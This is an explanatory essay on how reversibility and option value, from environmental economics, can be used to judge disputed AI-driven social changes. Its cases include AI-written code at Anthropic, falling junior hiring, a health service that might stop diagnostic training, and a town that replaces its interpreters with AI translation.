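# Reversibility and option value as a way to read disputed signs of AI-driven social change

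## Judging a disputed trend by whether it can be undone

The reversibility test is a proposed way to judge social changes whose value people dispute. Someone applying it temporarily sets aside whether a change is good and asks how hard it would be to undo if it turned out badly. Reversibility means the degree to which a named group can stop a change and restore what it removed, within a stated time and at a stated cost. The reasoning comes from the economics of irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a dam. In 2026, several writers applied versions of it to artificial intelligence.

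One example is the share of software that AI systems write. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share of more than 80% of merged code for May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the share has clearly risen, and it is rising at other firms too. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists 75% at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and 60% at Airbnb.

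Hardly anyone denies that this is happening. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, thinks it is good news. Thubron reports his view that Claude makes staff more productive and that the company has hired more people as a result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for his claim about productivity. It followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

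Other people who know the trade well are alarmed. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, the programmer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) argues that organisations put themselves at risk when they stop reading and writing code, because bad design takes months or years to show. He says experienced engineers can sense it earlier, through intuition built over long practice. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, tells his engineers to use AI but never to let it replace their own understanding. In Aaj Tak's *'AI तूने क्या किया?'* he compares the industry to someone speeding in a fancy new car they barely know how to drive. Many programmers seem to share the worry. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* cites a survey of 30,903 developers in which 59% said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school, with the loss of job skills among the top reasons.

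Better figures would settle some of this. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a batch of changes, and gives no figure for how much of Claude's code is used without a human reworking it. Nedelcu predicts that AI-written projects will decay into a mess, which a few years of maintenance records would confirm or refute.

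Even if an auditor supplied all of that and found that the code is sound and engineers really do get several times as much done, some objections would remain. One employee whom Anthropic quotes misses the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, and calls each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". The audit would give that person no reason to feel differently, nor would it persuade someone who thinks a society ought to contain people who understand the programs it runs on. Business Standard reports that Anthropic described the use of Claude to build the next Claude, in its filing, as an advantage that compounds, but also as something that could pose a considerable safety risk if it quickens the pace of progress. A measurement that showed a larger speed-up would therefore please an investor and frighten a safety researcher.

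Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, borrows two terms for this from the organisational theorist Karl Weick: uncertainty, which is a lack of information, and equivocality, which is a clash between interpretations of the same information. Li argues that more data cannot resolve equivocality, because the parties disagree about what the situation means and have to negotiate. The distinction is probably less clear than that, since people often work out what they value partly by seeing how things go. Still, enough of the dispute over AI-written code is equivocal that no study will end it.

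### Three versions of the test

The reversibility test is attractive because the investor and the worried programmer can disagree about whether AI-written code is good and still agree on how hard it would be to go back. What follows from their agreement depends on how much they want the test to settle, and three versions of the test are easy to confuse.

In the attention version, reversibility decides only what to watch first. This needs very little support, because nobody can monitor everything and finding out late does more harm where a change is hard to undo. Applied to software, the attention version already shifts the focus away from the 90% figure. Code is easy to reverse, since programmers keep old versions and can restore them. Changes to the workforce are harder to reverse. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and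 Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* gives the fall as one from 27% of technical hires to 9%, while technical hiring as a whole rose. A company that wanted to take the work back from Claude would need senior engineers, who start out as junior engineers. So someone using the attention version would track the junior share, and perhaps also how well the staff can explain the code they approve.

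In the burden version, people who want to continue a disputed trend that is hard to undo owe the others more justification than people who want to halt it. This version takes more defending. Its supporters have to show that halting is easier to reverse than continuing, which is not obvious in every case. For example, a firm that gave up AI coding while its rivals kept it might lose customers for good. Supporters also need a body with the standing to demand reasons, and an answer to the objection that the rule merely protects whatever is already in place.

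In the verdict version of the test, a trend is bad if it is hard to undo. This is false as a general claim. Public health officials wanted the eradication of smallpox to be permanent, and nobody counts that against it. A supporter could instead say that the loss of choice outweighs the benefits in a particular case. But then the supporter has to weigh the benefits, which reopens the dispute about value that the test was meant to set aside.

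### Four cases

Crossing the two questions, whether people agree about a trend's value and whether they could undo it, gives four cases.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on its value | Act on the agreed value; the test adds nothing | Act on the agreed value, but check the agreement carefully and act early |
| People dispute its value | Let it run and look again later | Watch it first; under the burden version, ask for reasons to continue |

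In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. Presumably everyone was glad, and an engineer could have withdrawn any fix that caused problems, so considering reversibility doesn't help us judge that change. People also agree that defamation with AI-fabricated evidence is bad, but a retraction seldom repairs the damage, so the response has to rely entirely on prevention.

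Disputes over changes that are easy to undo are more heated than they should be. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. Whether or not that is wise, the company can rewrite its job advertisements next month. People also disagree about whether the shrinking intake of juniors matters, but that trend is hard to undo because a firm cannot produce ten years of experience in one year.

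A trend can also move from the left column to the right while people argue about it. Path dependence is the way earlier choices shape which later choices are easy or hard. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which leaving the current course has become very costly or impossible. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a model of lock-in by the economist W. Brian Arthur to the habit of handing work to AI:

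$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $U_A$ is what one person gains from delegating when adoption stands at $n_A$. $P_A$ is the quality of the output, $C_A$ is the effort the process takes, and $r$ is the extra benefit each person gets from every further adopter, for instance through shared tools. In Arthur's original model, returns grow with adoption. The adapted model also makes quality fall as adoption rises, because people who delegate gradually lose the ability to check the results. Delegating still becomes more attractive with each new adopter as long as $r$ is larger than the loss of quality that adopter causes, divided by $C_A$. Each person then has a reason to delegate even though the work gets worse for everyone. No one knows how large $r$ is for software.

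Competition also makes the change harder to undo. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets Claude to build its own successors. If he is right, the company's revoking cost (the money, time and disruption involved in undoing the change) includes the risk of losing the business.

### Statements of the idea for AI

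The reversibility test has no standard statement, but there are several related proposals that draw on economics, environmental law and AI governance. The idea of quasi-option value comes from economics. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, and under it a threat of serious or irreversible damage can justify action before the science is certain. The proposals about AI draw on both ideas, but they differ considerably over what is irreversible and what to do about it.

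The most detailed proposal is the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI regulation, offers it as a supplement to existing frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. Regulators usually investigate after a system has caused harm, then impose a penalty or a correction. This works if the correction can restore what was there before. The preprint calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when nobody can restore functional equivalence within a period that matters for governance, so a working replacement would count as recovery even if it differed from the original. A harm crosses the Baseline when three conditions all hold: intervention cannot restore the affected system, the harm has changed trust or standing across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central authority can contain it.

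Regulators would then handle each case in one of four ways. Repairable harms from a product would stay with ordinary remedies. Irreversible but local harms would fall under strict liability, where the maker pays whether or not it was careless. Irreversible and systemic harms would call for precautions in the design, including traceable human oversight and records of where content came from. Job losses from automation that works as intended would be left to economic transition policy.

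Most disputed trends would end up in that last track, which helps least with them. The Baseline sorts harms, so its users must already have decided that the outcome is a harm. When Claude writes Anthropic's code, it does what the company wants. Transition policy would ease the consequences for workers without anyone asking whether the change should continue.

Two other papers deal more directly with the loss of human ability. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines a "reversibility threshold" beyond which a society can no longer rebuild lost expertise through its normal institutions. Rebuilding would still be possible, but it would cost so much for so long, in competition with AI systems that already do the work, that no institution could rationally choose it. The paper leaves open where the threshold lies in any real system. *The enrichment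 paradox* (2026) builds a mathematical model with a critical level of AI capability, $K^*$, at which dependence sets in abruptly. It proposes asking how capable AI may become in a given field before measures to preserve human capability are mandatory, rather than whether to adopt AI at all. One such measure is regular practice without AI, similar to a fire drill. This proposal is close to the burden version. The model also implies that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but that figure comes only from the equations, not from observing any society.

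*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) looks instead at the institutions that would have to reverse a change. It uses "retained option value" to mean an institution's practical scope for changing course after it has committed resources. To use that scope, the institution needs a way to record evidence of trouble, an authority that must respond with reasons, and the power to change a contract or withdraw a system. An institution that reviews an AI system and keeps it can still meet the standard if it documents its reasons and can revisit the decision. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) is closer to the attention version, since it says that people who deploy AI should work out which actions are materially irreversible and which human institutions keep a real power to interrupt them.

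The problem is easier for a single firm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI now, waiting, and running a pilot, which costs a limited sum and teaches the firm something while leaving it free to stop. The paper also repeats a caution from earlier work on investment: a staged decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses, and a real decision still to make. A whole society whose programmers are ceasing to program probably does not have all three.

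The broadest use of the idea concerns AI development itself. Advocates of a slower pace argue that the changes AI brings will probably be permanent and that people are still learning about the technology, so extra time before training the most powerful systems lowers the chance of a lasting poor outcome. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable global pause, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Critics answer that the argument applies too widely, since large changes are nearly always hard to undo and the same reasoning would have supported delaying the industrial revolution. An advocate can reply that AI researchers can learn from a delay, whereas people in the eighteenth century had little means of doing so. This seems right, but it doesn't account for what delay itself would lose. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option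 value" arguments* poses a question that covers both sides: if we do not act now, to what extent could a similar action later still bring similar benefits, with harms as low?

Opponents of regulation also use the concept. *The value of waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies it to legislation, arguing that lawmakers who wait can see where problems arise, while those who hurry may lock in the wrong rules. On this view, the statute is the commitment to be wary of. Whether the law or the technology is harder to reverse is partly a factual question, and the answer need not be the same everywhere. Legislatures do repeal statutes, though slowly. A company that hired no junior engineers for ten years would need about as long to train experienced ones, unless it could hire them from other companies.

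## Why keeping a choice open can be worth more than acting now

People who want to delay a law or a technology until they know more can appeal to a result from environmental economics. Conventional cost-benefit analysis recommends a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this rule can go wrong when the project is irreversible and better information about it will arrive later. Expected benefits that exceed expected costs are then not enough to justify acting now, because acting now means giving up the chance to decide with that information.

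Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner does not know how much people will value those forests in future, and the natural shortcut is to treat the average of the plausible values as the true one. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often. The result holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome, so the argument for waiting does not depend on being timid or pessimistic.

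The OECD gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but the forest's value is uncertain because it may or may not contain useful genetic material. If the government waits, it can find out and clear the forest only if it isn't valuable, whereas if it clears the forest now, it gets farmland even if the forest would have been worth more.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short proof. Let $A$ be the later value of the cleared land and $B$ the later value of the forest. Then

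$$E[\max(A,B)] \ge \max(E[A],E[B])$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left side is the average result for someone who learns $A$ and $B$ before choosing. The right side is the result for someone who has to choose on the averages alone. The informed chooser cannot do worse, because they could always ignore what they learned. The gap between the two sides is the quasi-option value of leaving the forest standing.

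### Traeger's two-period model

A positive quasi-option value does not by itself mean that the government should wait, since waiting also has a cost. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact rule for when the cost is worth paying. In his model, someone can carry out a project now or leave things as they are. If they carry it out now, it stays in place. If they leave things alone, they choose again later, and by then they will know some fact $\theta$ that they do not know today. Acting now is worth

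$$V(1) = u_1(1) + E[u_2(1,1,\theta)]$$

where $u_1$ is the payoff now and $u_2$ the payoff later, and a 1 in the brackets means that the project is in place. The worth of not acting now depends on what the person can do afterwards:

$$V^n(0) = u_1(0) + E[u_2(0,0,\theta)]$$

$$V^p(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x} E[u_2(0,x,\theta)]$$

$$V^l(0) = u_1(0) + E[\max_{x} u_2(0,x,\theta)]$$

Here $x$ is the later choice, 0 or 1. $V^n$ applies if the choice is now or never. $V^p$ applies if the person can postpone the project but will learn nothing by waiting, and $V^l$ applies if they can postpone it and will learn $\theta$. The formulas for $V^p$ and $V^l$ differ only in whether the person chooses $x$ before or after learning $\theta$.

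Traeger builds three quantities from these. The net present value (NPV) is the figure that a conventional analysis would report, $V(1) - V^n(0)$. The simple option value (SOV) is $V^p(0) - V^n(0)$, the worth of being able to do the project later using only today's knowledge. The quasi-option value (QOV) is $V^l(0) - V^p(0)$, the worth of learning for someone who has waited. Acting now is the better choice only if $V(1)$ exceeds $V^l(0)$. Subtracting $V^n(0)$ from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if

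$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

Acting now is better than waiting only if a project's net present value (NPV) exceeds the sum of its quasi-option value (QOV) and its simple option value (SOV). The SOV is easy to forget, but it belongs in the comparison because a person who turns a project down today can still take it up later. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. If everything is worth 10% less when it comes a period later, the QOV is 0.45 and the SOV is 0.9. The NPV is larger than either of them, but waiting is still better because together they come to 1.35. Acting now would be better only if delay reduced the project's value by more than a third.

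### A health service that could stop training

The rule is easier to see in a case closer to the disputes over AI. Suppose that a health service uses AI to interpret scans and is deciding whether to stop teaching its doctors to make diagnoses without it. All the numbers here are invented. Ending the training now saves money and teaching time worth 1. With probability 0.6, the systems later prove dependable and the change has a further value of 6. With probability 0.4, they fail in ways that only a doctor with the old training would catch, and the change has a further value of −8. Keeping the training is worth 0 in both periods. For now, assume that the service cannot bring the training back once the teachers have gone, and that by the later period it will know which outcome it faces.

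| | End training now | Keep training, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gain now | 1 | 0 |
| Later, if AI proves dependable (0.6) | +6 | +6, by ending training then |
| Later, if AI proves undependable (0.4) | −8 | 0, by keeping it |
| Expected total | 1.4 | 3.6 |

An analyst using the conventional method would compare ending the training now with keeping it for good. The net present value of ending it is $1 + 0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 8 = 1.4$, which is positive, so the analyst would recommend ending it.

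If the service waited but learned nothing, it would still end the training later, since the average later payoff, and so the SOV, is $3.6 - 3.2 = 0.4$. If it waited and did learn, it would end the training only in the good case, for an average payoff of $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$. The QOV is the difference, 3.2. This equals $0.4 \times 8$, the expected loss that the service avoids by keeping its doctors trained until it knows which case holds. QOV and SOV add up to 3.6, well above the NPV of 1.4, so the service should wait.

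Economists who study investment use the term "option value" for a different measure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it in a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, using the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will permanently be either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected value of $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of $773. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the difference, $173.

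For the health service, the Dixit-Pindyck value is $3.6 - 1.4 = 2.2$, whereas the QOV is 3.2. The difference of 1 is the immediate saving that the service gives up by waiting, which only the Dixit-Pindyck value deducts. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value means that waiting is better, whereas a positive QOV means only that learning would be useful to someone who waited, which could be true even if they ought to act at once. An opponent of an AI system who says that going ahead would destroy option value could mean either measure, so it helps to ask which.

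### When acting now is better

Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If ending the training saved more than 3.2 immediately, the service should end it, even though the later risk would be unchanged. This threshold equals the QOV, which agrees with a formula in Fisher and Hanemann, who show that when the project has the better average later payoff, the decision depends on comparing its immediate advantage with the option value.

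Acting is also better if the service will learn nothing by waiting, since waiting is then worth 0.4 and acting 1.4. The OECD notes more generally that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. If the service will learn something but not everything, the better choice depends on how reliable the information is. If it waits for a study that gives the right answer with probability $a$, whichever answer is right, and then follows it, waiting is worth $0.6a \times 6 - 0.4(1-a) \times 8$, or $6.8a - 3.2$. With a study that is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 2.92, which is still much better than acting now. If the study is right less than about 68% of the time, acting now is better.

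For the reversibility test, the most important change to the example is letting the service undo its decision. Suppose that, if things go badly, it can restore the training at a revoking cost of $c$, which includes any harm to patients before the doctors are ready. Ending the training now is then worth $1 + 3.6 - 0.4c$, which beats 3.6 whenever $c$ is less than 2.5. If $c$ is between 2.5 and 8, the service would restore the training after a bad outcome, but it should still have waited. If $c$ is above 8, it would do better to accept the damage than to restore the training. The argument for waiting therefore applies even to a change that can be undone, if $c$ is high enough. How high depends on what the service gains by acting early and how likely it is to regret it.

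All of these results except those on learning fit in one line. If $g$ is the immediate gain, $q$ the probability of the bad outcome and $L$ the loss it brings, the service should act now only if

$$g > q \times \min(c, L)$$

The size of the good outcome gives no reason to hurry. Raising it from 6 to 60 would make the change far more attractive, but it would be just as attractive later. AI enthusiasts often stress how large the benefits will be, as if that settled when to start. They would have a stronger case if they showed that waiting would itself cause a loss. For instance, if waiting would shrink the good outcome from 6 to less than about 2.3, the service should act now. A company that fears losing its market to faster rivals is arguing this way.

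Irreversibility therefore matters only when the outcome is uncertain and people can learn more before deciding. If the service were certain that the change would turn out well, permanence would be no reason to refuse it, and if it were certain of the bad outcome, it would refuse because 1 is less than 8, without needing to consider option value. Someone who objects to a trend because nobody can undo it also needs to say what people might find out, and roughly when.

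### Where the learning comes from

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption and defend it with the example of a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several major virus diseases, so breeders might develop a valuable crop from it. Researchers learn about the plant by searching its habitat and studying it, not by ploughing up the land.

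With AI, waiting often doesn't produce the information needed to decide. The health service wants to know how doctors who never learned to diagnose unaided will cope when a system fails, and it can probably learn that only where somebody has stopped teaching the skill. If everyone waits, no one finds out, and waiting is worth only 0.4.

A pilot avoids part of the problem. Suppose the service ends the training in a tenth of its hospitals, and this is enough to show how the change would go everywhere. The service saves 0.1 now, gains 6 across all its hospitals in the good case and loses 0.8 in the bad one. The total is $0.1 + 3.6 - 0.32 = 3.38$, which is far better than ending the training everywhere and only a little worse than getting the same information without a pilot. But the tenth has to be representative, and the result has to come in before the other hospitals lose their teachers.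 If the harm takes twenty years to appear, a two-year pilot would miss it and make the change look safe.

Pilots also raise a theoretical difficulty because they are partial steps, and the original proofs dealt with all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when people can choose how far to go. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the basic result, that the prospect of learning favours less irreversible action now, holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The result fails, though, when people are very unwilling to accept lower consumption in one period in exchange for more in another. The prospect of learning therefore doesn't always favour doing less, although it does for a yes-or-no decision like the one in the example.

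### How large the value is

The theory does not establish whether quasi-option value is usually big enough to change a decision. For the Mexican habitat, Fisher and Hanemann combined real estimates of supply and demand for corn with hypothetical probabilities of success. They assumed a 25% chance that preservation would yield any benefit. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for developing the land and only $0.763 billion for preserving it. Even so, the option value was $0.328 billion, so developers should have waited unless the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. Under a conventional analysis, any immediate advantage would have justified development.

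Field evidence is limited and mixed. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. People wanted compensation for committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more, and the amount was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. What people said they wanted may be a poor guide to what the information was worth.

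The OECD warns against double counting quasi-option value, which is the difference in value between deciding well and deciding as though delay were impossible. It is not a separate good that a forest or a skill possesses, like timber or beauty. An analyst who has already compared acting now with waiting and learning has included it, and should not add it again as an extra reason for caution.

### From uncertain facts to disputed values

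In the health service example, everyone agrees that missed diagnoses are bad, and the only question is whether they will happen. Much of the dispute over AI-written code is instead what Li calls equivocality, which the model was not designed to handle.

The model carries over fairly well to one person who is unsure what is good. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that people should value moral information in the same way as factual information. It defines moral information as anything, such as an argument or an experience, that ought to change someone's beliefs about a fundamental moral question.

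In one hypothetical case, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria prevention, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value. She gives a 1% chance to the view that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, in which case the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years. The campaigns' expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should choose malaria prevention. But if she could find out for certain which view is right, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to do so. If she could only consult moral philosophers who are right 90% of the time, she should pay up to $2.3 million. At 75% accuracy, the figure is about $300,000. At 70% it is zero, because she would still fund malaria prevention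 even if the philosophers told her that the hens' conditions matter.

An official at the health service could be in the same position. Suppose she knows that the AI will work, that patients will do a little better, and that in thirty years no doctor will be able to diagnose without it. She is 60% confident that only the patients' results matter, in which case the change is worth 6. She is 40% confident that a profession that cannot work without its machines has lost something more important, in which case the change is worth −8. If she expects to settle on one view before the later decision, the calculation is the same as before and she should wait.

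Her reflection would have to be capable of changing what she does. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, show how much depends on this. They model a society that is using up a fixed stock, such as oil, without knowing how much later generations will value it. At some unknown date, the value of consuming the resource will be multiplied by $1+\alpha$ with probability $q$, or by $1-\beta$ with probability $1-q$. The average multiplier is

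$$\Gamma = q(1+\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\beta)$$

If $\Gamma$ equals 1, so that the possible rise and fall balance out, the society should use the oil at the same rate as it would without uncertainty. It should conserve more only if it expects people to value the oil more on average.

This result is consistent with the earlier ones, including Traeger's example with balanced chances in which waiting is clearly better, because the news in the oil model changes nobody's behaviour. It multiplies the value of all future consumption by the same number, which leaves the best way of using up the remaining oil unchanged. When Beltratti and colleagues let people value the stock for its own sake, as they might a forest, news about values can change what people do, and the uncertainty can justify conserving either more or less. "Our descendants may see this differently" is therefore a weaker argument for keeping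 a choice open than it sounds, and its advocates have to say what those descendants would do differently. The model also assumes that later judgement will be worth following.

The official must also measure both views on one scale, which is harder. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a man who believes human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but wonders whether the two matter equally. If they do, animals may matter 10,000 times more than he thought, and he risks a grave wrong each time he eats chicken. Or humans may matter 10,000 times less, and hardly anything is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate.

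The official has the same problem. Her figure of −8 assumes that if professional skill matters in itself, it matters a great deal compared with the patients' results, and no clinical trial could test that assumption. If she set the loss at 2 instead, ending the training now would be worth $1 + 3.6 - 0.8 = 3.8$, and she should go ahead. The same is true for any loss below 2.5.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguishes between losing options and losing something distinctive that nothing else can replace. He thinks the first idea best fits climate change and the second fits the extinction of a species. He also points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. Option value gives a reason to pay extra for flexibility, but Sunstein thinks the idea of a distinctive loss offers only a way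 of thinking about the problem, not a particular policy. A doctor who mourns the passing of unaided diagnosis may well have a distinctive loss in mind, which a calculation of option value would not address.

### People who are sure and disagree

The model fits worst when several people have made up their minds. Suppose a hospital manager is certain that ending the training is worth 6 later, and a senior physician is certain that it is worth −8. By the manager's estimate, acting now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. By the physician's, acting now is worth −7 and waiting is worth 0, because she would never end the training. Neither expects to learn anything that would change their mind, so the quasi-option value is zero for both. They disagree about whether to wait because they disagree about what the change is worth.

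The share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, so an outsider can't recover the earlier result from the fact that 60% of the staff side with the manager and 40% with the physician. We also have no reason to think that the manager's 6 and the physician's 8 are in the same units, since each number only measures how strongly one person ranks the outcomes by their own standards. And no event in the later period will reveal which of them was right.

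Most people are less certain than this, and the model can help them even without a common scale. Suppose the manager admits some chance that he will come to share the physician's view, and that by his own reckoning the change would then be worth −8. With an immediate gain of 1, he should prefer to wait unless he is more than 87.5% sure that he is right. A manager who is 80% sure therefore has reason, on his own figures, to keep the training for now. If the physician also admits some doubt, her reason for waiting commits her to reopening the question later and to ending the training if the answer goes against her. Opponents of a technology who ask for a delay do not always intend to make that commitment.

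Even if both are completely sure, someone could still defend a delay as fair. By the manager's reckoning, he loses 1 out of a possible 7 if he waits one period. By the physician's, acting now permanently destroys what she cares about. It seems reasonable to ask the manager to make the smaller sacrifice, and this requires no comparison between his units and hers beyond the thought that losing a seventh of what one wants is easier to bear than losing all of it. But this is an argument about how people should treat each other when they disagree, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result does not support it. The argument also applies only to a short delay. If the physician can renew the pause each time it runs out, the manager loses another 1 every period, and after six periods he has lost as much as the later benefit was worth to him.

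## What makes a social change reversible, and for whom

In the health service example, a single number, $c$, stood for everything it would take to bring back the lost training. Anyone calculating $c$ for a real change must first decide what would count as restoring the old state and who would have to do it.

These questions may not have sensible answers. Every change is irreversible in the sense that time passes, like the afternoon of tennis in Sunstein's example. But almost nothing is irreversible if the test is whether people with unlimited time, energy and money could undo its effects. On either reading, the reversibility test would be useless because it would give the same answer for every trend.

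Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. In thermodynamics, irreversibility concerns entropy and is a feature of practically everything that happens, so this sense is too broad to help anyone choose between policies. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore the lost function. An economist who calls an investment irreversible, such as an advertising campaign, means that the investor cannot get the money back. People who worry about social change usually mean something like the doctor's sense, but the economist's also matters, because money that a society has sunk in one system is no longer available for another.

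An invented case illustrates the narrower senses. A town's last twelve professional interpreters work in its hospital and court. Ten cover the languages of recent immigrants, and the other two cover a regional language that a few hundred people, most of them elderly, still speak. The council replaces all twelve, who together cost it €600,000 a year, with an AI translation service that works well and costs €100,000 a year. Either side can end the contract on three months' notice.

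### Degrees of reversibility

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost.

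Substitutability has to come first, because nobody can work out a revoking cost without knowing what would count as success. On Verbruggen's account it depends on how much weight people give to the strict identity of the lost thing and how much to the job it did. The town's revoking cost changes with that choice, and also with the date:

| What would count as restored | After six months | After six years |
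|---|---|---|
| Accurate translation, by any means | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Competent human interpreters in every language | €60,000 and one month | €900,000 and three years |
| The same twelve people | €60,000 and one month | Impossible, because two have died |

After six months, the council only has to offer each interpreter €5,000 to come back, but by six years it has to find and train new ones.

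The revoking cost does not include the extra €500,000 a year that human interpreters cost. The council used to pay that amount, and counting it would make every change that saved money look hard to undo. But if the hospital has spent the savings on eight nurses, it would have to dismiss them to bring the interpreters back, and the revoking cost does include that disruption.

Whether three years is a long time depends on what one compares it with. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reprints two definitions from the UN's climate panel. In the panel's fifth assessment report, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery would take substantially longer than the timescale of interest.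 Under the first definition, the town's change looks irreversible, since the council can dismiss twelve people in a morning and may need years to replace them. Under the second, the answer depends on whose timescale is used. A council that plans twenty years ahead could treat three years as a setback, but a patient who starts chemotherapy next week cannot.

### Whose time and money

The revoking costs in the table are the council's, but a cost that one party can easily meet may be far beyond another's means. In Kisarawe District, Tanzania, the British company Sun Biofuels took a 99-year lease on village land to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub. The company destroyed a swamp that gave local people water in the dry months. They used to reach water in 15 to 30 minutes, but afterwards had to walk up to 10 kilometres. Anyone with earth-moving machinery could have dug the swamp out again, but the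 villagers could not afford to hire it, so for them the damage was irreversible.

The company went bankrupt after five years. The villagers did not get their land back, because their rights to it had passed permanently to the state and Tanzanian law had no procedure for returning them. The central government helped arrange compensation. The Dutch firm Bioshape, which ran a second jatropha project, also went bankrupt. Its wealthy investors were free of their debts and moved on to other businesses, and its foreign managers found new jobs.

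A permanent loss can also make other losses harder to reverse. A village with $10,000 in savings could repair a broken well for $6,000. If it permanently loses half its savings, it can no longer afford the repair, even though the price hasn't changed. It then has to ask a government or an aid agency, which may have other priorities. The effect is worse when people lose what they would have used for the repair. The twelve interpreters were best placed to notice the AI's mistakes, and they would also have trained their successors.

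The council is in the best position of those in the town who lose something. It can end the contract and, for some years at least, raise the money to rebuild. Residents are in a worse position, since a patient who distrusts the AI cannot hire an interpreter for herself if nobody in town does the work.

The interpreters cannot stop the change. A 30-year-old interpreter might retrain as a nurse and recover her income within a few years, so her financial loss is largely reversible. A 58-year-old colleague will probably have retired by the time the council changes its mind. If the council then trains twelve new interpreters, it will have reversed the change for the town but not for him.

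The supplier has thousands of customers, so hardly anything about the change is irreversible for it. It can leave on three months' notice, and it might drop the regional language if too few people use it. Either would leave the town with neither the AI nor the interpreters. Much as with the investors in Tanzania, the supplier can withdraw most easily and has the least to restore. The definition of reversibility therefore has to name a group, because the town may be able to restore the council's budget without restoring what nearly everyone who relied on the interpreters lost.

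### Stopping a change and undoing it

Closing the plantations did not undo the harm they had done. Bergen (2017) argues in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* that a technology is fully reversible only if people can stop its further development and spread and can also undo its undesirable results, which may be material, institutional or symbolic.

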